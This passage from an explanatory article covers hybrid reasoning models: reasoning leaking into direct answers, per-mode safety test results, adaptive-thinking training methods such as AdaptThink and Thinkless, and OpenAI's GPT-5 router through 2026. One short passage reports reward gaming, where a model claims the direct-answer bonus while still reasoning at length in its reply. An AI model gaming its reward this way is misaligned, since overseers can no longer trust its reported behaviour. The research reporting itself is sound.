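Leakage is a problem for anyone who turns off thinking to save time or money. At Claude 3.7's price of $15 per million output tokens, a direct answer would cost about 4.5 cents from the hybrid in the controlled comparison and about 0.6 cents from the non-thinking-only model. A thinking budget would not help, because it applies only to tokens inside the thinking block. The user may also have to read the model's false starts. In an example from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Qwen3-8B works through a geometry problem with thinking off, writes "Wait — this is not correct" partway through, and ends with the wrong answer, though it solves the same problem in thinking mode.

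Yet the extra text often makes direct answers more accurate. When the group's recipe cut direct answers on MMLU's science and mathematics questions from 2,014 tokens to 957, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 60.6 per cent. Path-Lock Expert's non-thinking score on the AIME fell from 40.0 to 3.3 per cent when Wang and colleagues retrained it on direct answers that a stronger model had condensed to leave out the reasoning.

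A separate model does not necessarily give short answers either. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen's 4B Instruct model from July 2025 wrote 9,932 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME, with about two reflection words in each answer. It scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent for Path-Lock Expert with thinking turned off. This supports the suspicion that long visible working contributed to the July Instruct models' high mathematics scores. On GPQA, the same model wrote only 445 tokens per answer, so it seems to adjust the length of its working to the task.

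Both readings are partly right, because the studies count several kinds of text as leakage. Given the equation with the nested square roots, a model can test the four roots in a few lines and give the correct one, which is ordinary working that a direct answer may need. Abandoning a solution halfway and starting again is closer to what the user tried to turn off. The difference in length can be large. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 75 per cent on MATH 500 with 641 tokens per answer and no reflection words, while the controlled hybrid needed 2,971 tokens to reach 77.4 per cent. This is not a controlled comparison, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had Qwen's full post-training, but it shows that a model can get most of that accuracy without long detours.

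Removing everything that looks like reasoning may therefore make non-thinking mode much less useful. A better aim is to make short answers as accurate as possible and leave longer reasoning to thinking mode, where users expect to pay for it and can limit it.

### Does a safety test in one mode cover the other?

A model might refuse a harmful request in one mode and comply in the other, even though both modes use the same weights. Two studies tested this by sending Qwen3 models harmful requests with thinking off and on. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four models with up to 8 billion weights. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports results for three with 8 billion or more. The table gives the percentage of final answers that an automated judge classified as harmful.

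| Study | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3-14B | 32.3 | 35.6 |
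| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3-32B | 30.9 | 41.5 |

Thinking made harmful answers more common in every comparison, by 1.7 to 10.6 percentage points. Only rates within the same row can be meaningfully compared, because the studies used different requests and judges. This also explains how Qwen3-8B can have two such different rates. Latif and colleagues found statistically significant differences for the three smallest models.

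Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found more mixed results on 1,128 harmful requests. Thinking made mid-sized models safer but larger ones riskier, which they attribute to the larger models' strong tendency to help. Their safety score combines ten measures, including whether the model recognises harmful intent in its reasoning and how rich its whole response is. Some of these may favour thinking mode even if the final answers are no safer. The rate of harmful answers is easier to interpret when deciding whether to release a model.

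Separately trained models can also differ in safety. Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open family whose Instruct and Think models share a base model but have different weights. On two sets of harmful requests, the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers 3.9 and 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.6 and 15.3 per cent for the final Think model. The two differed in their training data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause. But splitting a hybrid into two models would not by itself remove the difference in safety.

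In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, hybrid models scored higher with thinking than without on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Among the hybrids built with the paper's recipe, the Qwen model scored 61.5 per cent with thinking and 56.5 without, the Llama model 58.8 and 41.0, and the Phi model 70.5 and 67.0. These scores measure whether answers are true, not whether a model is honest about what it knows.

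The better mode can also depend on how many false alarms the operator will accept. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested reasoning models as detectors of unsafe text and of hallucinations. The models were generally more accurate overall with thinking, but they did better without it when false alarms had to stay below 1 per cent of harmless cases. A company that screens millions of mostly harmless messages might need such a strict limit, and could choose the wrong mode if it looked only at overall accuracy.

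Some evidence suggests that the decision to refuse forms before a model begins to reason. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish eventual refusals from eventual compliance at the first position generated by Qwen3-8B and three other reasoning models. The distinction weakened during the thinking passage and became clear again near its end. An early decision might explain why the two modes often give harmful answers at similar rates, but an early signal does not guarantee that the model will make the same decision in both.

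A developer can test the safety of each mode separately and publish both results. A good result in non-thinking mode does not show that the weights are safe, because anyone who downloads Qwen3 can turn thinking on with one setting. A company that offers a model only through its own service can lock that setting, so it could reasonably approve one mode alone. If users can read the reasoning in thinking mode, the test has to cover the reasoning too. Latif and colleagues assess the reasoning separately from the final answer because it can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal.

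Approval of a single mode would also no longer be valid once the developer trained the model further. Zhu and colleagues trained only in non-thinking mode and still moved the boundary between the modes, so an update meant for one mode can change the other. Even with Path-Lock Expert, both modes need new tests after an update, because training in either mode changes the shared attention. With adaptive thinking, testers also have to let the model choose the mode, as customers do, and check whether it skips thinking on requests where thinking would have changed the answer.

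## Training a model to decide whether to think

A model that chooses its own mode has to weigh what thinking would add against what it would cost. Suppose a right answer is worth V to the user. The model has a chance p₀ of being right without thinking and p₁ with it, and thinking adds c to the bill. Thinking then pays when

V × (p₁ − p₀) > c

Suppose a right answer is worth V = $0.50 and thinking costs c = $0.16, the price of about 10,700 thinking tokens on Claude 3.7. On an easy question, thinking might raise the chance of a right answer from 0.95 to 0.97. That gain is worth 1 cent, less than the cost of thinking, so the model should answer at once. On a hard question, thinking might raise the chance from 0.25 to 0.80, a gain worth 27.5 cents, so the model should think first. Across 800 such easy requests and 200 hard ones, thinking about all of them costs $160 and adds $63 worth of right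 answers, while thinking only about the hard ones costs $32 and adds $55.

The rule depends on how much thinking helps rather than on how hard the problem is. If a problem is so hard that thinking only raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.02 to 0.05, the gain is worth 1.5 cents and the model should answer without thinking.

To apply the rule, the model must estimate both chances before it has solved the problem. V is also usually unclear from the prompt, since a calculation for a homework exercise can look the same as one for a bridge. In practice, the developer decides how much extra computation a gain in accuracy justifies, and sets this during training or through an effort setting.

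In May 2025, three groups of researchers published methods for training a model to decide whether to think. They tested the methods on models with at most 7 billion weights.

### AdaptThink: a bonus for skipping thought

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) started from two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers and that think about every question. As a first test, the researchers made the larger model skip its reasoning by giving it an empty thinking block. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH 500, the model was about as accurate without thinking as with it, and on the easiest level it was slightly more accurate without thinking.

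They then trained the models to answer directly as often as possible without becoming less accurate than before. Each attempt at a question received this advantage:

A = δ × S + R − R_ref

S is 1 if the model skipped thinking and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_ref is the original model's success rate on the same question, measured over 16 attempts before training. The bonus δ was 0.05 in the main experiment.

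The average advantage is therefore δ + p₀ − R_ref for a direct attempt and p₁ − R_ref for a thinking attempt. Thinking has the higher advantage when p₁ − p₀ > δ, which is the threshold rule with δ in place of c/V. A δ of 0.05 corresponds to a right answer being worth 20 times the cost of thinking. In the example, where a right answer is worth 50 cents and thinking costs 16 cents, δ would be 0.32.

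The original models almost never skip thinking, so ordinary reinforcement learning would have no direct answers to reward. To keep both modes in the training data throughout, Zhang and colleagues made half of the attempts begin with the marker that closes the thinking block and the other half with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright". The model wrote the rest, and the update corrected for the forced openings. Answers on MATH 500 fell below 2,000 tokens with this step, but without it they shrank to about 3,500 and then grew again.

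| Model and test | Accuracy before and after (%) | Tokens before and after | Answered directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.0, 83.1 | 978, 480 | 86.9 |
| 1.5B, MATH 500 | 80.6, 82.0 | 4,887, 1,782 | 76.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4, 31.0 | 12,073, 6,679 | 40.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9, 91.0 | 682, 309 | 99.6 |
| 7B, MATH 500 | 90.2, 92.0 | 3,674, 1,875 | 76.6 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5, 55.6 | 10,306, 8,599 | 6.3 |

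Both models skipped thinking less often on the AIME than on the easier tests, but the small model still skipped it on 40 per cent of AIME problems, far more often than the larger one. The bonus may explain this, because the model receives δ even when its direct answer is wrong. On a problem it cannot solve either way, answering directly therefore brings a higher reward than thinking. This is correct under the threshold rule, though a user might prefer to be told that the model could not solve the problem.

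The higher accuracy probably comes mostly from the extra reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems. With no bonus, the small model's average accuracy rose by 5.5 points, more than with any other setting, and its answers were still a third shorter. With δ at 0.1, answers became 64.5 per cent shorter and accuracy fell by half a point. Outside mathematics, both models skipped thinking less often. On MMLU, they did so on only 16 per cent of questions and were at least as accurate as before.

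### Thinkless and the collapse into one mode

Training a model to decide whether to think often produces one that always thinks or never does. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) explains that the choice depends on a single token and that small advantages reinforce themselves. If direct answers earn slightly higher rewards at first, the model tries them more often, so training rewards them more often. Soon the model hardly ever thinks, and it no longer produces the examples that would show when thinking is better.

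The length of the answers can add to the imbalance. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a model to begin each reply with one of two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for long reasoning. The usual training method averages the update over all tokens in a reply, so the control token has a weight of about 1/500 in a direct answer of 500 tokens and about 1/5,000 in a reasoned answer of 5,000 tokens. A success with thinking therefore strengthens the choice to think only a tenth as much as a direct success strengthens the choice to answer directly. When they tested the usual method, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 replies per update were long after 120 updates.

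Thinkless first teaches the model both styles by supervised fine-tuning. Each training question has a long answer from R1 and a short one from a small Qwen mathematics model, so the two styles start out about equally likely. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 1 for a right short answer, 1 − γ for a right long answer and −1 for a wrong answer of either kind. To prevent the collapse, Fang and colleagues separated the update for the control token from the update for the answer:

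update = α × (control token) + average over the answer's tokens

The weight α stays at 1/1,000 however long the answer is. Thinking became more common early in training, because it was more accurate, and then less common as the short answers improved. With a much larger weight of 0.5, the model settled too soon on long reasoning for questions it had not yet learned to answer briefly.

The reward again implies a threshold. The average reward is 2p₀ − 1 for a short answer and (2 − γ)p₁ − 1 for a long one, so thinking is better when p₁ − p₀ > γp₁/2. Unlike AdaptThink, Thinkless penalizes thinking only when the answer is right. On a nearly hopeless problem, the threshold is therefore close to zero, and even a slight chance of success justifies thinking. This fits the model's behaviour on the AIME, where it thought about every problem.

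Compared with the original 1.5B model, Thinkless used 55 to 67 per cent fewer tokens on four mathematics tests. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point on three of them and fell from 86.1 to 81.8 per cent on MATH 500. Some of the saving came from shorter answers in thinking mode. On the AIME, the model never skipped thinking, but its answers still shrank from 18,063 to 7,099 tokens.

### Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models: comparing both modes on every question

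AdaptThink and Thinkless need problems with checkable answers. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) extends the idea to open-ended requests by using a separate model to score answers that a fixed rule cannot check.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 1.7 million examples. The thinking examples are R1's verified solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science, and the direct ones come from simple questions in real conversations. In the second stage, the model answers each question several times in each mode, and its answers can earn two rewards. The first goes to every answer in the mode with the higher average score, after a margin of 0.2 is applied in favour of answering directly. This reward affects only the token that opens the mode. The second goes to the best answer within each mode and affects the whole text. Neither mode can drop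 out of training, because the model uses both for every question.

To measure how well the models chose a mode, the researchers also had each model answer every problem in MATH 500 in both modes. They counted the better-scoring mode as the correct choice, or the one with the shorter answer in a near tie. Choosing at random would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The 7B model chose correctly for 34.2 per cent of problems after the first training stage, when it still thought too often, and for 71.9 per cent after the second. The 1.5B model improved only from 41.4 to 54.4 per cent.

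During the second stage, the 7B model came to think less on MATH 500 and the 1.5B model more. The threshold rule predicts such a difference, since a weaker model is less likely to be right without thinking and so needs to think about some questions that a stronger model can answer directly.

The final 7B model also improved on other tests, from 56.7 to 66.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME and from 14.0 to 26.0 on Arena-Hard. As with AdaptThink, these gains come from the whole round of reinforcement learning, so they do not measure the effect of choosing a mode alone.

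### L1: obeying a requested length

Instead of letting the model choose, a developer can let the user set a length and train the model to keep to it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

r = C − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer that misses the requested length by 500 tokens earns 0.85.

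This reward makes the model fill the requested length even when a shorter answer would do. The researchers therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the requested length as an upper limit. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly at the limit, more if it is shorter, and less if it is longer, down to zero. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same starting model trained without length instructions, often with up to half the tokens that the exact version used.

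L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than Muennighoff and colleagues' method of interrupting the reasoning when both had 512 or 1,024 tokens. A model that is given the limit at the start can choose a shorter route to the answer. For example, with only a few hundred tokens for the equation with the nested square roots, it could skip rechecking the algebra and have enough tokens left to test the four roots.

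On mathematics, average lengths were within about 3 per cent of the request. Individual answers may have missed it by more, because long and short ones cancel out in an average. On other subjects the error was 20 to 40 per cent, so L1's control of length only partly carried over from mathematics. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a reasoning model from the Korean company Naver with the same two rewards and limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

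### What later work improved

Rewarding direct answers can also teach a model to choose a direct answer but reason at length in the reply, which still earns the bonus. This happened a little with AdaptThink, where the share of the 7B model's direct answers containing words such as "Wait" rose from 0.9 to 4.2 per cent. Limiting the length of direct answers helps, but a single limit is too loose for easy questions and too tight for hard ones. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) sets a separate limit for each question. When the model thinks, it writes a clean solution after its reasoning, and the length of that solution indicates how long a genuine direct answer should be.

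Kassenaar and colleagues used fixed limits, but with three modes instead of two. Their 1.5B model chooses between a direct answer of up to 1,024 tokens, brief reasoning of up to 3,000 and long reasoning with no limit of its own. An answer that overruns its limit counts as wrong, so a brief mode cannot quietly take over the hard problems. To prevent collapse, they added a correction to each attempt's advantage:

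β × (1/3 − f)

Here f is the share of attempts that chose the same mode, and β sets the strength of the correction. The correction raises the advantage of right answers in rare modes and lowers that of wrong answers in common ones. On MATH 500 the model used 41 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. Training needed no supervised stage and took only 90 steps. An equal split between modes is meant to keep all three in use, but it does not follow from the threshold rule. A company with mostly trivial requests would want far more than a third of them answered directly.

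An earlier version with two modes collapsed on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The puzzles are similar in difficulty, so the model had no differences in difficulty to learn from. A model can learn when to think only if its training questions vary in how much they benefit from thinking.

Collapse remained a problem even for models that had learned both styles first. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes a model that could either think or answer directly after supervised training, but soon stopped thinking altogether during reinforcement learning. The remedy, as in Thinkless, was to give the mode token its own training signal.

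AdaptThink charges the same price for a thinking passage of 500 tokens as for one of 15,000. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, made the bonus for a right answer depend on length:

λ = exp(−T × a / τ)

T is the length of the attempt, τ is the original model's average length on that question, and a is 0.9 times its success rate. A direct answer always receives the full bonus. An attempt of average length receives 41 per cent of the bonus if the original model always solved the question, and 91 per cent if it solved it one time in ten. The model can therefore think at length about hard questions without losing much of the bonus.

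Shim and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on the 2024 AIME, counting a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was right. All five models in the table have 1.5 billion weights.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0 | 14,195 |
| AdaptThink | 44.7 | 5,806 |
| Thinkless | 46.7 | 11,023 |
| When2Think | 56.0 | 10,236 |
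| DeepScaleR-Preview | 58.0 | 8,473 |

When2Think was clearly more accurate than the two earlier methods. But on hard mathematics, DeepScaleR-Preview did about as well with fewer tokens, using ordinary reinforcement learning and no choice of mode. Both models were trained from the same original model on the same collection of problems. Choosing a mode helped on the easier problems of GSM-Plus, where When2Think matched DeepScaleR-Preview's accuracy with 23 per cent fewer tokens.

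### Where thinking adds little

The value of training a model to decide whether to think depends on how often thinking fails to help. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence. In the simplest task, the model received all the intermediate questions and answers and only had to mark which steps depended on which. Qwen3-32B scored 0.985 without thinking and 0.992 with it, where 1 means the model found every dependency and added no false ones. Few users would find such a small gain worth the extra computation.

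The result changed when the same model also had to answer the intermediate questions. Thinking raised its score for those answers from 0.419 to 0.579. Both tasks use the same source questions, so a model or router that classified requests by topic would make the same choice about thinking for both tasks and be wrong for one of them.

Thinking also helps unevenly on visual problems. Twelve open models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family, answered questions about 3D objects built from coloured blocks. Thinking raised their average accuracy at counting the colours by about 14 percentage points. At counting the blocks of each colour, it raised accuracy only from 0.7 to 1.0 per cent, while people were right 93 per cent of the time. Thinking made the models worse at counting the total number of blocks. They were limited to 1,024 thinking tokens by default, but raising the limit lowered their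 accuracy on total counts further.

Similarly, two models trained for long reasoning wrote answers 3 to 8 times as long as those of a model trained to check its perception, but scored lower on average. *ThinkWise* (2026) offers the explanation that if a model misreads the picture, further reasoning builds on the mistake. The models had different training, so length alone may not explain the lower scores.

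On many other tasks, however, more thinking still improves accuracy. According to DeepSeek figures reported in *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. By the threshold rule, the higher setting is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than about 11 times the cost of the extra tokens. This condition would hold for most professional work but fail for much bulk processing.

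### Inside the network or outside it

A router, like the one in GPT-5, is a separate component that makes the same decision. Fang and colleagues compared Thinkless with a router that used a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to judge each question's difficulty, then sent the question to either a reasoning model or a fast one.

| Test | Thinkless, accuracy (%) | Thinkless, share with thinking (%) | Router, accuracy (%) | Router, share with thinking (%) |
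|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.3 | 100 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| MATH 500 | 81.8 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 25.0 |
| Minerva Algebra | 94.6 | 25.9 | 92.5 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 13.3 | 85.9 | 2.4 |

The router did better on the easiest test, but sent more than half of the AIME problems to the fast model. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the router lacking information about what the two models can do. Their comparison favours Thinkless, however, because only Thinkless was trained on its own successes and failures. A router trained on the success rates of both models would also have information about p₀ and p₁.

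The network still has an advantage over a router, because it processes the question with the weights that will answer it before writing its first token. Its choice can therefore reflect how hard the question is for that network. A router has to be trained to predict this for another model, and retrained whenever the developer improves that model. In Thinkless, the probability of choosing to think varied smoothly across MATH 500, from almost zero for plain calculations to one for a problem that needed more understanding. But the 7B hybrid mentioned earlier chose the correct mode only 72 per cent of the time, so a network can estimate its own abilities poorly.

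In principle, a single network can also switch modes partway through an answer. Given the equation with the nested square roots, it might start a direct answer, arrive at four possible roots and only then recognize that the problem needs care. AdaptThink, Thinkless and the Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models do not allow this because they fix the mode with the first token, which makes them in this respect routers built into the network. Training may even discourage switching, since a model that starts reasoning in the middle of a direct answer looks the same as one that is exploiting the bonus. The model can still change its approach within thinking mode or between the steps of agent work.

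A developer who trains this decision into the model gives up a separate router that others can inspect and replace. An operator can log a router's choices, test it alone, move its threshold or swap it for a better one without changing the models. In AdaptThink the threshold is part of the weights, so Zhang and colleagues had to train a new version of the model for each of the six values of δ they tried. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) makes the decision easier to inspect by having the model request thinking through a visible tool call. Thinkless's control token is also visible, and an operator could read its probability and apply a different threshold.

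The visible choice shows only which mode the model selected, however. The model can still reason within a direct answer, as Zhu and colleagues found in Qwen3, so an auditor would also have to count the tokens and read the replies. With separate models, by contrast, changing the router cannot alter what either model can do.

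## GPT-5: a router between two models sold as one system

OpenAI used a router on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a separate reasoning model and a router that chose between them. Altman had promised in February that users would no longer have to pick a model, and OpenAI presented GPT-5 as "one unified system" that could answer quickly or think for longer.

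### One name for several models

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the fast model answered most questions and "GPT-5 thinking" handled the harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* labels the two models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Each had a mini version, which took over once a user reached a usage limit, so up to four models could answer under the name GPT-5. Pro subscribers could also use GPT-5 pro, which applied more computing power to each question.

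The router chose between the models based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools needed and what the user explicitly asked for. For example, someone who sent the equation with the nested square roots could add "think hard about this" to make the router more likely to choose the reasoning model.

OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. These signals can conflict, since a user may prefer a response because it is better or only because it came sooner. OpenAI can measure correctness only where it knows the right answer. It has not published how it weighted the signals or how often the router chose the wrong model.

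Users who had reached the limit got a mini version regardless of how difficult their question was. OpenAI still used such fallbacks in July 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant Mini became the new fallback for the fast model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it did not appear in the model picker.

GPT-5's best-known scores did not apply to every answer. OpenAI reported 94.6 per cent on the 2025 AIME, but it ran its tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the most a ChatGPT user might get. A user whose question went to the fast model got an answer from a different network. OpenAI also treated the two models as separate when it assessed their risks. As a precaution, it classified "GPT-5 thinking", rather than GPT-5 as a whole, as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards against misuse.

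OpenAI wrote in both the announcement and the system card that it planned to integrate the capabilities into a single model "in the near future".

### The API had no router

Programmers who used GPT-5 through the API chose a model themselves. Willison described the ChatGPT version as "a weird hybrid that switches between different models", using "hybrid" to mean a combination of models rather than one network with two modes. He described the API version as simpler, with three sizes (regular, mini and nano) that each ran at one of four reasoning levels. These were the thinking model and its smaller versions, so developers got a reasoning model with effort levels, much like the open gpt-oss models released the same week.

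*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists prices per million output tokens of $10 for GPT-5, $2 for the mini model and 40 cents for nano. At those prices, 8,793 tokens of reasoning, R1's average on competition problems, would cost about 9 cents, 2 cents and a third of a cent, respectively. The article also lists models without reasoning among the options for developers.

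A developer could measure one model's accuracy and cost at one effort level and keep using that combination. ChatGPT users could not, because the router might send similar questions to different models, and OpenAI kept changing the router through further training.

### A bad first day

The router broke almost immediately. Altman said on 8 August that it had been out of action for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to adjust when the router chose the reasoning model and to make it clearer which model was answering.

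GPT-5 replaced five models for signed-in users, including o3 and GPT-4o, and at launch only paying users could select GPT-5 Thinking directly. Many users complained that OpenAI had taken away models they liked and hidden the choice between the new ones. With the old model menu, someone who got a weak answer could try o3 instead.

The idea of routing predates GPT-5. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that systems made of several models went back to about 2018. He added that, because OpenAI's models are closed, outsiders could not rule out that GPT-4 had also used a router.

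Within about a week, OpenAI brought back a model picker, which it had set out to abolish. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that users could leave the choice to the router with Auto or pick one of the models with Fast or Thinking. GPT-4o also returned. Altman expected most users to want Auto.

OpenAI added another control on 17 September, after users said that GPT-5 Thinking could take longer than they liked. Plus and Business subscribers could choose between Standard and Extended thinking time, and Pro subscribers could also choose Light or Heavy. OpenAI made Standard the default, although Plus subscribers had Extended before. A Pro subscriber could therefore let the router choose the model, or choose one and set how long it should think.

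### Routing conversations about distress

In September 2025, OpenAI was also using the router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. Such messages may be short and intellectually simple, but OpenAI routed them by subject because the models differed in how well they responded to someone in distress.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the new name for the fast model, with guidance from mental health experts. OpenAI said that Instant now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and began sending them to Instant instead because it responded faster. The rule applied when a user had selected Auto or any model without reasoning, so it could override a user's choice of an older model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

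The router let OpenAI send distressing conversations to the reasoning model before the company could retrain the fast model. After the retraining, a reasoning model was no longer necessary for them. A developer with one network could raise the effort level for such conversations instead, but this would help only if the network responded better when it reasoned. If it didn't, the developer would have to retrain it or keep a second model.

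### The rollback for free users

On 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning for users of the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking in the tools menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. In the release note, OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice", though Free and Go users could no longer choose the router.

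WIRED reported more about the decision, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises its story. The explanations came from different places:

- OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.
- An unnamed source familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer.
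- The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models cost OpenAI money. OpenAI did not give cost as a reason.

The best-known figures come from Altman, who said shortly after the launch that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. Free users could already ask for reasoning before GPT-5, so the figure of under 1 per cent suggests that hardly any of them used it until the router could select it for them.

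Altman's figures do not measure whether those people got better answers. They also cover only August, and OpenAI published no later figures. If only about 7 per cent of free users were still getting reasoning in December, the router could not have reduced daily use noticeably unless the wait put many of them off. The share may have grown by then. Neither OpenAI nor the unnamed source said how many users were lost, so the size of the effect is unknown.

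The Decoder also says the rollback removed a safety feature, because the router had sent conversations with signs of distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests. Free users probably lost less protection in conversations about acute distress than this suggests, because OpenAI had already been sending those conversations to Instant for two months.

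### From two models to one slider

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, it said that GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model, used "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions, and that GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted its thinking time more precisely than before. Instant could now either answer directly or reason first, which resembles adaptive thinking in Claude, but OpenAI kept a separate reasoning model, and the Auto router still chose between the two. A difficult question could now involve two decisions, as the router chose a model and that model then decided how much to reason.

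The two lines were still separate in March 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking. Models with different version numbers and release dates almost certainly have different weights.

OpenAI merged its programming models with its general models before it merged its fast and slow ones. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, as the first model to combine the training of the Codex programming models with that of GPT-5. GPT-5.4 then brought this programming ability into the general reasoning model.

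OpenAI changed ChatGPT's menus faster than the models behind them. On 17 March, it turned Auto into a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking" in a configuration menu. In June, it renamed the options for Plus and Pro after amounts of effort: Thinking Standard became Medium, Extended became High and Heavy became Extra High. Users could let Instant switch to Medium when a question needed more reasoning. The picker now looked like the effort setting of a single model, although Instant and Medium were still different models.

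GPT-5.6, the next generation, came in three sizes named Sol, Terra and Luna. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) advised readers to start with the best model available to them at its lowest reasoning setting and raise the setting if the answer disappointed them. Users who follow this advice choose the amount of reasoning by trial and error instead of leaving the choice to a router. This takes longer when the first answer is poor, but users can judge an actual answer before requesting more reasoning, whereas the router had to predict whether an answer would be good enough.

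In August, OpenAI replaced the options for Plus and Pro with a slider. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says the slider lets users choose how much thought goes into each response. But KNTS's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* reports that the lowest position still used GPT-5.5 Instant, while Medium and High used GPT-5.6 Sol. Moving up from the lowest position therefore switched models, much as OpenAI's "Reason" button had done in early 2025. The Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement says the update brought the "experience" of Instant and Thinking closer together, which doesn't imply that they share weights.

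In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, The Decoder doubted that five effort levels would help people who had largely ignored the model switcher. By Altman's figures, fewer than 1 per cent of free users chose reasoning when they had to select it themselves, so a control with more levels is unlikely to change much for the rest.

The table summarises who decided whether ChatGPT reasoned. "By hand" means that the user chose.

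| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Router | Router, or GPT-5 Thinking by hand |
| 11 December 2025 | Instant, or Thinking by hand | Router, or either model by hand |
| 17 March 2026 | No change | By hand, with automatic switching as a setting |
| 10 June 2026 | No change | Effort level by hand, with automatic switching from Instant to Medium as a setting |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" button | Slider, with automatic switching still available |
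| 14 September 2026 | No change | Slider only |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol from Instant to Extra High, GPT-6 Astra for the Pro option |

### What is left of automatic switching

OpenAI removed automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users on 14 September 2026, thirteen months after launching the router. Free and Go users had lost it the previous December, so no personal plan still had it. OpenAI gave no reason in the release note. Some business customers may have kept it longer, because the announcement covered only Plus and Pro, and OpenAI was still moving Enterprise workspaces to the new controls that autumn.

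ChatGPT can still change models automatically "for safety purposes", although the router no longer serves its original purpose of choosing a model by difficulty. OpenAI's release note does not include what triggers a safety switch or which model takes over.

ChatGPT Voice also still uses something similar to the old router. It runs on a separate speech model and, since 9 September 2026, has been able to call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or reason through a harder question. The user chooses the larger model and its effort in advance, and the system determines when to use it.

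### Are Instant and Thinking now the same network?

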